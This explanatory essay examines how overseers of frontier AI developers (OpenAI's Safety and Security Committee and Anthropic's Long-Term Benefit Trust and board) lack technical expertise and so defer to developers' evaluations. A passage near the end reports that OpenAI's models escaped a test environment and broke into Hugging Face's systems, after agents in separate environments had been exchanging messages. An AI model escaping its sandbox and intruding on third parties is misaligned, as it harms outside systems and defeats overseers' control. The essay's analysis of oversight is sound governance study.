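# How gaps in technical expertise lead AI overseers to defer to developers

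## Who oversees frontier AI developers and what they are asked to decide

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies that train these models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have to judge whether a new model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and whether their precautions are good enough. The developer's own researchers and managers make this judgement first. The people whose job is to check it are called overseers. They sit on company boards, board committees, trusts and ethics councils, or work in government testing institutes.

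Overseers who have never trained or tested a frontier model must assess technical evidence, and the people best placed to explain it usually work for the company under review. The easy course is to defer, which means adopting the developer's judgement instead of assessing the evidence themselves. The overseers then keep formal authority, the legal right to decide, but the developer gains real authority, which is effective control over the outcome.

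An overseer can lack information, time or independence as well as expertise. A committee of excellent scientists may be short of information because the company has withheld it, or of time because the briefing arrived the evening before the launch. Its members may lack independence because they own shares in the company. These failures look much alike from outside but need different remedies. For example, a specialist adviser does little for a committee that gets its papers too late.

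### Evaluations, thresholds and safeguards

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and developers use the results to judge risk. In 2024, Anthropic tested its models against a benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model's score depends partly on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to bring out its full ability through prompts, tools and repeated attempts.

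Developers sometimes fail to use basic techniques for drawing out a model's capabilities during testing. In an October 2024 review, which remains on its page of safety policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked such techniques. These included best-of-N, in which testers collect several answers and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they have the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The company thought there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities. Still, a low score can result from a weak model or a weak test, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

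A threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer has promised extra precautions. Safeguards are those precautions, such as filters that block dangerous requests or security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A safety framework is the developer's written policy listing the risks it tests for and the safeguards each level of risk requires.

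OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. In May 2026, the company said this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

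Some thresholds are far from anything a test can measure directly. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, a model reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace the company's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress runs at double its expected rate, plausibly because of the automation of research. In February 2026, applying an earlier version's threshold for AI research ability, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The current policy calls for a strong argument and does not fix in advance which evaluations will settle such questions. An overseer therefore has to judge an argument that rests only partly on test scores.

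### Four kinds of overseer

A board of directors has the widest powers. It appoints and supervises the chief executive, so it can legally stop a release by instructing managers or replacing them. Boards usually delegate detailed work to committees, and Anthropic's board has one for safety and risk, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026.

Trustees stand a step further back. They hold shares or powers for a stated purpose, and Anthropic's trustees use theirs to choose directors.

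Ethics councils and similar bodies advise companies, which can accept or reject the advice. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that company's plan for a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group through which experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners would work closely with its staff.

Government testers run their own evaluations, but their access may depend on the developer's consent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) mentions agreements with the AI Safety Institutes of the United States and Britain (both since renamed) to work together on standards and on research into emerging risks. Such a research agreement does not give the testers the right to block a release.

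### The Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the strongest safety powers lie outside the company that sells the models. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls that company and appoints and removes its directors. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object to the change on conditions set out in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

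Under the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the foundation's board. The foundation and the company must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, including its processes for developing and deploying models. The SSC can also require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even where the risk thresholds would permit it. The foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to these powers.

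The SSC can halt a release that has met the safety framework's thresholds, so the framework does not bind the committee. It can refuse a release because it finds the tests unconvincing or a threshold too lax. But the committee has to find these faults itself, because the release has passed under the framework's own rules.

The SSC's chair sits on the foundation's board and cannot be a director of the company, but may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The chair also receives whatever the company's board regularly receives, plus any other information that board gets about the safety and security of AI and of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most kinds of work). If managers never send a test result to the company's board, the chair has no right to it under this clause.

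Under another, broader clause, the foundation may call on the company's employees, research and models, free of charge, as far as it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. This clause seems to let the foundation have someone repeat a test, but the foundation would first have to suspect that the test needed repeating.

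The memorandum also addresses independence by requiring SSC members and company directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed the restructuring, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained. Because the rule covers only motives, directors who follow it can still misread a test report.

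The attorney general also had to rely on the developer. According to the memorandum, the office is "expressly and solely relying" on information and representations from OpenAI. The office may hire experts at the foundation's expense, but only to review a list of matters that includes a change of control or mission but not model releases.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic

Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026, has a different arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The trustees do this through a special share that carries no claim on profits and no vote on general shareholder business, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most of that business, including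 the election of the other three directors. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date, as Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

Anthropic's trustees mostly choose board members, who supervise the company's decision-makers. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" and did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

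The trustees have a broad right to information. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explains that trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse some requests, for example those for confidential customer information or those whose expense or effort is clearly unreasonable and manifestly exceeds the benefit to the trust. The trustees also get advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as one example.

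The lawyers' account dates from the trust's early days, when the plan was for it to elect three of five directors. For years outsiders had few other sources. Four days before the prospectus appeared, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic then filed the trust agreement as an exhibit to the prospectus.

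According to the Bilanz article, the trust can also block important decisions. Anthropic's scaling policy gives it one such power over Risk Reports, the documents in which the company sets out the dangers of its models and why it is going ahead despite them. If a report relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers other companies' models already pose, both the board and the trust must approve it. Since April 2026, the trustees can also demand an external review of a Risk Report, they must approve the reviewers, and the company must brief them regularly.

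These rights are weaker than the power to elect directors, because the scaling policy is voluntary and the board can change it after consulting the trust. Morley and colleagues write that the original design lets a large enough majority of shareholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trustees.

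### One release decision, step by step

Suppose OpenAI is preparing to release a model and needs to know whether it has reached High capability in biology. The company's staff choose the evaluations, run them and write up the results. In this example, they give the model one attempt at each question, and it scores a little below the level they associate with High. The SSC will learn the score, and perhaps how the test worked, only from the staff's write-up.

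The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own safety leaders from several departments. The group compares the results with the framework and can recommend release, further evaluation or stronger protections. In this case it accepts the score without questioning it, finds the model below High and recommends release. The committee now depends on the company's work a second time, because from this stage on it receives an interpretation of the evidence that already includes the doubtful judgments.

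Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, management then approves or rejects the group's recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, according to Stokel-Walker. The SSC oversees these decisions but does not take part in making them. Unless the committee asks, management again chooses what to tell it about the alternatives that management considered.

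Under arrangements OpenAI announced in 2024, company leaders brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee can delay a release until its concerns are addressed. The committee also receives regular reports on technical assessments and has regular contact with the safety and security teams. All of this information comes from within OpenAI. Contact with staff is probably the committee's best chance of learning something that wasn't prepared for it, but a member has to think to ask, for example, how many attempts the model had at each question. The answer could change the committee's decision even if nobody has lied or hidden anything.

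Anthropic's procedure follows much the same order, but its overseers normally come in later. The company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each new model, although it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. The board and the LTBT receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback only after that.

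The prospectus is less clear on this point. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in it that such decisions go to the board. Under the scaling policy, two members of the company's management make these decisions in ordinary cases.

The internal feedback is valuable to an overseer without technical training because it can show where the company's own specialists disagreed. But it also comes from the developer, and only after the decision. External review could add a view from outside the company, but the policy requires it only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report has significant redactions, or if the LTBT requests it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first of those conditions a very high bar. When a review is required, the reviewers get the report up to a week after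 the board and the trustees do, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before its overseers consider the report, and may later require this.

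## What technical expertise means and which overseers lack it

For an overseer of frontier AI, technical expertise is the ability to work out what a test result implies about a model, and what it leaves open, without relying on the developer's interpretation. Credentials are a poor guide to whether someone can check a safety decision, because a distinguished scientist may never have looked at a model's test results.

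The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two levels of ability in a field. People with contributory expertise can do the work, which in AI means training models or designing and running evaluations. People with interactional expertise can't do the work but can discuss it competently with those who do. Collins himself is the best-known example. He had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, and in a 2006 experiment he and a specialist answered the same questions about the field. Of the nine physicists who read both sets of answers, seven could not tell which were the specialist's, and the other two thought Collins was the specialist.

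Interactional expertise is enough for much of an overseer's work, such as following a briefing and noticing when an answer doesn't address the question. But an overseer who has only this kind of expertise can't rerun a test to check the result. Collins acquired his interactional expertise by talking to practitioners for years, and in frontier AI many practitioners work for developers. An overseer who learns from them is likely to pick up their assumptions as well.

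### Training, research and knowledge of the risk

"AI expertise" covers several kinds of knowledge, and one person seldom has them all. People who have trained frontier models know how much a model tends to improve between an early version and the released one, and whether extra training on some kind of task would raise the model's score. Developers publish little of this knowledge, and it goes out of date quickly.

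Academic machine-learning researchers understand how models learn, and they can run their own experiments on models whose weights are public. University groups rarely have the computing power to train anything close to a frontier model, so most academics know about frontier training secondhand.

A specialist in a risk area, such as biology or cybersecurity, may know little about neural networks but can say whether a test measures something dangerous. If a model answers written questions about growing viruses, a virologist can judge whether those answers would get a novice past the steps where laboratory work usually fails, whereas a machine-learning researcher would have to rely on someone else's assessment.

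Testing is another separate skill. An engineer can spend years making models more capable without ever having to show that a model *can't* do something, which a developer needs to show when it says that a model is below a threshold.

### Reading one reported result

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved a difficult hacking task in 5% of attempts. An attacker can often try again and needs to succeed only once, so a 5% success rate is further from failure than it sounds. Over 50 independent attempts, the model has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^50).

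Whether the 5% or the 92% matters more depends on the attack. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer can guess wrong many times with little consequence, while an intruder inside a guarded network may set off an alarm at the first mistake. A security specialist can judge better than a machine-learning researcher which situation the task resembles.

Now suppose the report lists 50 failures in 50 attempts. The model's true success rate could still be well above zero. If the rate were about 6%, a run of 50 failures would happen only 5% of the time, so the test rules out higher rates at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. A model with a 5% success rate would fail all 50 attempts about one time in 13. A model with a 1% rate would do so about 61% of the time, yet it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 500 attempts. To rule out a rate of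 1%, the testers would need about 300 failures in a row.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which can easily be false. If the 5% is an average over 20 tasks, the model might solve one task every time and the other 19 never, so more attempts would add nothing. Or it might have a 5% chance on each task, in which case 50 attempts per task would probably solve nearly all of them.

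Any numerate trustee could do this arithmetic once someone had pointed out the need for it. It takes more experience to know what to ask next. A practised tester would probably want to know:

- How many attempts did the model get at each task, and does the score count the average attempt or any success?
- Did the successes come from a few tasks or from all of them?
- What tools, time and computing budget did the model have, and was its score still rising when the budget ran out?
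- Which version did the team test? An early version may be weaker than the released one, and a version with safety training may refuse a task that it could do.
- Has anyone read the records of the failed attempts? They can reveal a broken tool, or a model that stopped one step short.
- Had the model met the tasks or their solutions in training, and did it seem to recognise the situation as a test?
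- How do skilled people score on the same tasks, and would success bring an attacker much closer to doing harm?

A good statistician from any field would think of the first two questions. People who have run evaluations and seen them go wrong would more easily think of the next four. The last requires knowledge of the risk area.

### How much the testers' effort changes a score

The question about budgets matters because elicitation can change a score substantially. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker with modest resources could improve a hacking agent, a model that works through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. They tested an open-weight model on a set of security puzzles called InterCode CTF. Their methods included repeated attempts, more rounds of interaction, automatic prompt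 rewriting, and further training on the model's own successful attempts. With a budget of eight hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, they raised performance by more than 40% relative to the starting score, without help from a stronger model.

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute found that models performed much better in simulated cyber attacks when allowed to work for longer. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), by Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, reports tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. One required a 32-step attack on a company and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The researchers varied the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) that each run could use. Going from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved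 performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model. The researchers saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

The model mattered more than the token budget. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. So weak elicitation won't usually make a strong model look like one from two years earlier. But a model close to a threshold could land on either side of it, depending on the budget its testers chose. Both studies concern hacking, where a computer can check each success, and the gains may be different in biology.

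### Five overseers against the definition

Ben Bernanke, an economist, chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and won a Nobel prize for research on banks and financial crises. He could easily follow the arithmetic of 50 failed attempts. The Federal Reserve also supervises banks, which generally know more about their own risks than a supervisor does, so he has faced the overseer's problem himself. But when the LTBT appointed him in July 2026, Anthropic said he would bring expertise on how AI is changing the economy and would contribute to the company's economic research. That work would not teach him how a tester gets the best performance out of a model.

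The physicist Chris Stubbs, who joined the trust in October, comes closer. He worked on the team that discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and later became the first project scientist of what is now the Rubin Observatory in Chile, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). He has also written about how hard it is to reproduce AI-assisted research when models give different answers to the same question. This is close to the problem of repeated attempts, so he might well ask how many attempts there were.

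Stubbs uses AI in his research every day, and he advised Harvard's arts and sciences faculty on generative AI until shortly before his appointment, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). Daily use teaches a person how a model helps with ordinary work, but less about how a determined attacker could use it. His successor as adviser, the astronomer Douglas Finkbeiner, had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic. Finkbeiner has presumably seen more of how a developer works from the inside, but an overseer with that history would be less independent.

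Collins and Evans's term "referred expertise" fits Stubbs well. It means skill gained in one field and applied indirectly in another, as when a scientist who has managed one large project takes charge of another in an unfamiliar subject. Such a person knows how experiments fail and how teams convince themselves of a result. The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, praised Stubbs's leadership of large scientific collaborations. That experience should make him a better questioner than most, though he would still need someone to explain what a reasonable token budget is.

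Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and has worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress. Anthropic presented his appointment as a response to the growing overlap between AI capabilities and geopolitical risk. He can judge what might follow if a foreign government stole a model, but his published career includes no work on determining whether a model scored low because it was weak or because its testers gave up early.

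Paul Nakasone, a retired general on OpenAI's board, led the National Security Agency and U.S. Cyber Command. He knows cybersecurity about as well as any overseer knows a risk area, so he could judge whether the simulated network in a hacking evaluation resembled a real target and whether a model's success would matter. That knowledge helps much less with a biology evaluation or a dispute over how the model was prompted.

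Zico Kolter heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and chairs OpenAI's SSC. He is the only one of the five with contributory expertise in machine learning. He co-wrote a 2023 paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which showed that computer-generated strings of text could make several leading chatbots answer requests they were trained to refuse. When OpenAI's staff tell him that a safeguard works, he can draw on his own experience of breaking safeguards to assess the claim. But his background is academic, and he would have to rely on others for biology and for much of what happens inside a frontier training run.

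### Who sits on each body

The table shows the memberships most recently reported before December 2026. "Machine-learning researchers" means people who have done this research as a career, at a university or a company.

| Body | Members | Machine-learning researchers |
|---|---|---|
| LTBT (October 2026) | Neil Buddy Shah, chair (global health); Richard Fontaine (security policy); Ben Bernanke (economics); Chris Stubbs (physics); one empty seat | None |
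| Anthropic's board (October 2026) | Dario Amodei (chief executive); Daniela Amodei (president); Yasmin Razavi (investment); Reed Hastings (co-founder of Netflix); Chris Liddell (former White House official); Vas Narasimhan (medicine); one empty seat | Dario Amodei |
| OpenAI Foundation's board (September 2026) | Bret Taylor, chair (software); Sam Altman (chief executive); Adam D'Angelo (software); Sue Desmond-Hellmann (cancer medicine); Paul Nakasone (military, cyber security); Adebayo Ogunlesi (finance); Nicole Seligman (law); David Vélez (banking); Robin Vince (banking); Zico Kolter; Paul Christiano | Kolter, Christiano |
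| Board of OpenAI's company (September 2026) | The foundation's directors except Kolter and Christiano, who attend without a vote | None with a vote |
| SSC (September 2026) | Kolter, chair; D'Angelo; Nakasone; Christiano | Kolter, Christiano |

At Anthropic, the director with direct experience of building frontier models is the chief executive, who also approves the company's risk assessments before the board sees them. In October, loops listed the board's seven seats. The trust had elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, but had not yet replaced Jay Kreps, who resigned in May.

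The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL. Narasimhan is a physician-scientist who runs the drug company Novartis. When Anthropic announced his appointment, Daniela Amodei said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. He has therefore often had to judge whether evidence of safety was good enough, in an industry with strict rules on how companies gather it. A drug executive knows what a proper trial looks like and could reasonably ask why a model's evaluation lacks some feature of one, but AI evaluation has few such rules, so he would have no settled standard for judging the answer.

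OpenAI has put its researchers on the committee but kept them off the company's board, as OpenAI's *Our structure* set out for Kolter in October 2025. This is meant to protect their independence, but it leaves no machine-learning researcher among the company's voting directors. Several of those directors know software well. D'Angelo, for instance, runs the question-and-answer site Quora and was once Facebook's chief technology officer, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

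The SSC has become much more technical since it began. OpenAI (2024) named Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman as the committee's first directors, and Nakasone joined a few weeks later. None was a machine-learning researcher, and Altman was in effect overseeing himself. Inside Philanthropy's June 2026 profile of Seligman does not mention the committee, but its profiles of Kolter, D'Angelo and Nakasone do.

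When Christiano arrived in September 2026, he brought the experience that Kolter lacked. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later evaluated frontier models for the U.S. government, according to the OpenAI Foundation. However, he left OpenAI before ChatGPT existed, so even he will need to ask the staff about current training methods.

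### The trust since 2023

Christiano was also one of the LTBT's first five trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* names the others as Jason Matheny, who ran the policy research organisation RAND Corporation, and three heads of charities: Shah, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Only Shah is still on the trust. The trust has never had a technical majority, and it started with one machine-learning researcher but now has none.

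Anthropic's descriptions of the trust have changed along with its members. In 2023, the company listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields, followed by national security, public policy and social enterprise. In July 2026, it said that Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar together had experience in global health, national security, law, policy and economics. Stubbs has since added experience in physics. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

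This mix can be defended, since transformative AI would affect economies and wars as well as computer systems, and the trustees' main job is to choose directors. But choosing directors can also require technical expertise. To fill the empty seat with a safety specialist, the trustees would have to tell a strong candidate from one who merely speaks well, and they have no machine-learning researcher among them to help. They would also lack that help when a Risk Report that relies on marginal risk needs their approval.

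### What expertise can't supply

Even the SSC, the most technical of these bodies, can act only on the information it receives. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain says that a team at OpenAI had noticed agents from separate test environments exchanging messages as early as May, but didn't understand the significance. The campaign found no public information on whether the SSC heard about these earlier failures. If it didn't, the committee lacked information, and adding another professor would not have helped. Technical experts can also miss warning signs, as the team that noticed the messages did, even though it worked at a frontier developer.

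The committee's members are also part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. A tester may need days to read the records of failed attempts. Kolter and Christiano have the expertise to know why someone should read them, but that expertise doesn't give them the time to do it.

Overseers' independence varies separately from their technical expertise. Anthropic's trustees, whatever they know about machine learning, hold no shares in the company and are paid only for their time. Even so, Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first global affairs officer. Two of OpenAI's overseers, Vélez and Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain regards as a possible conflict of interest. Christiano kept his post as a government adviser when he joined the foundation's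 board, but in that post he withdrew from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

Christiano doesn't want outsiders to treat his presence on OpenAI's board as a guarantee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of humans losing control of AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He hoped to bring expertise to the committee, but said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices. He argued that the rest of the world should judge developers by behaviour and results it can verify from outside.

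## When deferring to the developer is reasonable and when it is not

An overseer can follow the developer's advice without deferring to it. Suppose a company's staff conclude that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, and a committee allows its release. If the members read the records of the model's failed attempts and reached the same conclusion themselves, they agreed with the staff after checking. If they accepted the conclusion because the staff know more, they deferred. If they privately thought the test was too weak but voted yes to avoid a fight with the chief executive, they submitted to pressure.

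The minutes of the meeting could look the same in all three cases. But if the staff had made a mistake, members who checked would have had some chance of catching it, while members who deferred would have repeated it. Members who gave in to pressure might have seen the mistake and voted yes anyway, so they need more independence rather than more expertise.

Counting vetoes doesn't show whether an oversight committee is deferring to the developer. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) points out that a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. A committee that has never halted a release might be deferring every time, or might be so well informed that managers don't bring it weak cases.

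### The argument that formal power adds little

The case against relying on overseers without technical training runs as follows:

1. The overseer lacks the expertise to assess the evidence behind a safety decision.
2. Without that expertise, the overseer cannot test the developer's account of the evidence.
3. An overseer who cannot test the account decides as the account recommends.
4. So the overseer's formal power adds little to safety.

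Whether an overseer has enough expertise depends on who its members are and what they are deciding. Kolter and Christiano can assess a claim about how well a safeguard resists attack, so lack of expertise is not a reason for the SSC to defer to the developer on that question. It may be a reason when the same committee has to decide whether a model could help a novice grow a virus.

Non-experts can still check experts in some ways, such as by asking a second specialist or comparing a report with earlier ones. If overseers without technical training regularly caught errors in developers' reports in these ways, premise 2 would be false.

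An overseer also doesn't have to accept whatever it can't test. The SSC, for example, has the power to halt a release, so it could refuse every release it doesn't understand. That policy would block good releases along with bad ones, and few committees could keep it up for long. But a record of overseers withholding approval until someone convinced them would refute premise 3.

The conclusion could be wrong even if all three premises were right. Managers who must defend a proposal before a committee may prepare it more carefully, or drop it if it is weak. Evidence of this effect would be plans that a developer changed because it expected a review, but outsiders seldom see such changes. Aghion and Tirole describe another use of formal power, in which an uninformed superior approves a proposal only after her subordinate has given her information that rules out the harmful options. This works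 if she can easily verify the information, so it would work less well with test records that take a specialist days to interpret.

### Why relying on experts can be rational

The philosopher John Hardwig thought that relying on experts was often rational. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he argued that a layperson with no evidence for a claim can rationally believe it if they have good reason to believe an expert has evidence for it. He thought this was true even if the layperson couldn't do the research, judge its quality or follow an explanation of it.

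A layperson's reasons for deferring are facts about the expert, such as her training and the inquiry she has carried out. They add nothing to the evidence for the claim. If five trustees accept a tester's conclusion, it is no better supported than when only the tester believed it.

Hardwig thinks people who insisted on judging everything for themselves would do worse, because their beliefs would be crude and untested. Scientists rely on one another too. He gives the example of a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how the team arrived at a given number in it. He even argues that a layperson may raise objections but must let the expert decide whether they have merit. Applied strictly to AI oversight, this would mean that a developer's staff decide whether the committee's criticism of the developer's own test is valid.

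But Hardwig makes an exception that applies to much of an overseer's work. A layperson can rationally refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith, or is covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure from them. He adds that bias matters more when the listener is a layperson, because fellow experts can test an argument regardless of the speaker's motives. An overseer who learns about a model only from the developer's staff is in the layperson's position, and the staff work for the company that wants to sell the model.

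Hardwig's argument also applies only to claims for which there can be evidence, such as how often a model solved a hacking task. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on how much danger other people should have to bear, and a tester has no special authority on that question. If the experts disagree, he thinks a layperson should suspend belief where possible. For a committee with a launch date, the closest option is to postpone the launch.

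### A model of who really decides

Aghion and Tirole use a simple mathematical model to explain how someone can have the right to make decisions but make few of them. A principal, such as a board of directors, has formal authority over an agent, such as the company's management. They can carry out one of several projects or do nothing. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and at least one is so bad that neither party would pick one blindly.

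The principal learns what every project would lead to with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. If the principal learns it, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent does, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it. If neither does, nothing goes ahead. The agent therefore has real authority in (1 − E)e of cases. With the overseer as principal and the developer as agent, some illustrative values give these results:

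| E (overseer informed) | e (developer informed) | Overseer decides | Developer decides | No project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 9% | 1% |

E can be low for reasons other than a lack of expertise. A superior with too many responsibilities has little time to investigate each one. Aghion and Tirole show that she is also more likely to approve a proposal unexamined when the decision is urgent. They observe that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to approve them. They also suggest, without working it out formally, that a late proposal may deserve extra suspicion, because a subordinate whose project his superior would dislike benefits from giving her less time to study it.

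Accepting the agent's proposal makes sense only if the two parties' interests are close enough. In the model, this closeness is α, the share of the principal's best possible payoff that she can expect from the agent's favourite project. If her best payoff is 1, she can expect E + (1 − E)eα before subtracting the cost of her own investigation.

Knowledge helps an overseer most when the developer's interests differ most from the overseer's. Suppose the developer's knowledge, e, is 0.9 and the overseer raises its own, E, from 0.1 to 0.5. If their interests are closely aligned (α = 0.9), the expected payoff rises from 0.83 to 0.91. If they are poorly aligned (α = 0.2), it rises from 0.26 to 0.59, more than four times as much.

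Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that α is above zero, so the principal would rather have the agent's favourite project than no project. They acknowledge that an uninformed principal's authority becomes entirely ineffective only because of this kind of assumption. The assumption is doubtful for an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer's favourite option could be disastrous, an overseer who knows nothing about it may do better to refuse.

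Making the overseer better informed can also weaken the developer's incentive to investigate. The developer investigates in the hope of getting its favourite project, but a well-informed overseer will often choose something else. Suppose that raising the overseer's chance of being informed (E) from 0.1 to 0.5 caused the developer's chance (e) to fall from 0.9 to 0.5. If their interests were closely aligned (α = 0.9), the overseer's expected payoff would drop from 0.83 to 0.73. If their interests were poorly aligned (α = 0.2), it would still rise, from 0.26 to 0.55. In this example, closer oversight would leave the overseer worse off only if the developer was already fairly trustworthy.

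This warning doesn't apply to all oversight. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, as with tax evasion or embezzlement. In those cases, closer checking makes people behave better. Checking that a developer ran the tests it promised is ordinary monitoring. The loss of initiative is a more serious worry when staff have to search for dangers that nobody has listed yet.

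Formal power can also discourage candour. In one version of the model, the agent can share information that makes the principal's investigation easier. He gains from sharing it only if her favourite project would give him, on average, a share of his own best payoff greater than e. If e is 0.9, that share must exceed 90%. If their interests are further apart than that, he does better to keep quiet, so an overseer with reason to distrust a developer can't count on it to volunteer information.

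### What the law allows directors to rely on

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code (*§ 141. Board of directors*), their directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on outside experts if they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and the expert was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf. As worded, these two conditions apply only to outsiders, so a director can rely on the developer's own staff slightly more easily than on an independent tester.

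The section covers committee members and, unless their charters provide otherwise, the governing bodies of corporations without shareholders. That should include the OpenAI Foundation's board. The section does not mention trustees, such as those of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The protection can defeat a claim for damages but not the underlying claim that the directors failed in their duty, as Uebler (2010) explains in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*. Shareholders can overcome the protection by showing, for example, that the directors did not actually rely on the expert, chose the expert carelessly, or missed something so obvious that no advice could excuse them.

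In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to protect directors who had relied on their chairman. Trans Union's board had agreed to sell the company for $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. The directors had no documents, only a 20-minute talk by the chairman, Jerome Van Gorkom, about an agreement he had not read. He had based the price on calculations of whether a buyer could finance the purchase with borrowed money, which were not meant to show what the company was worth.

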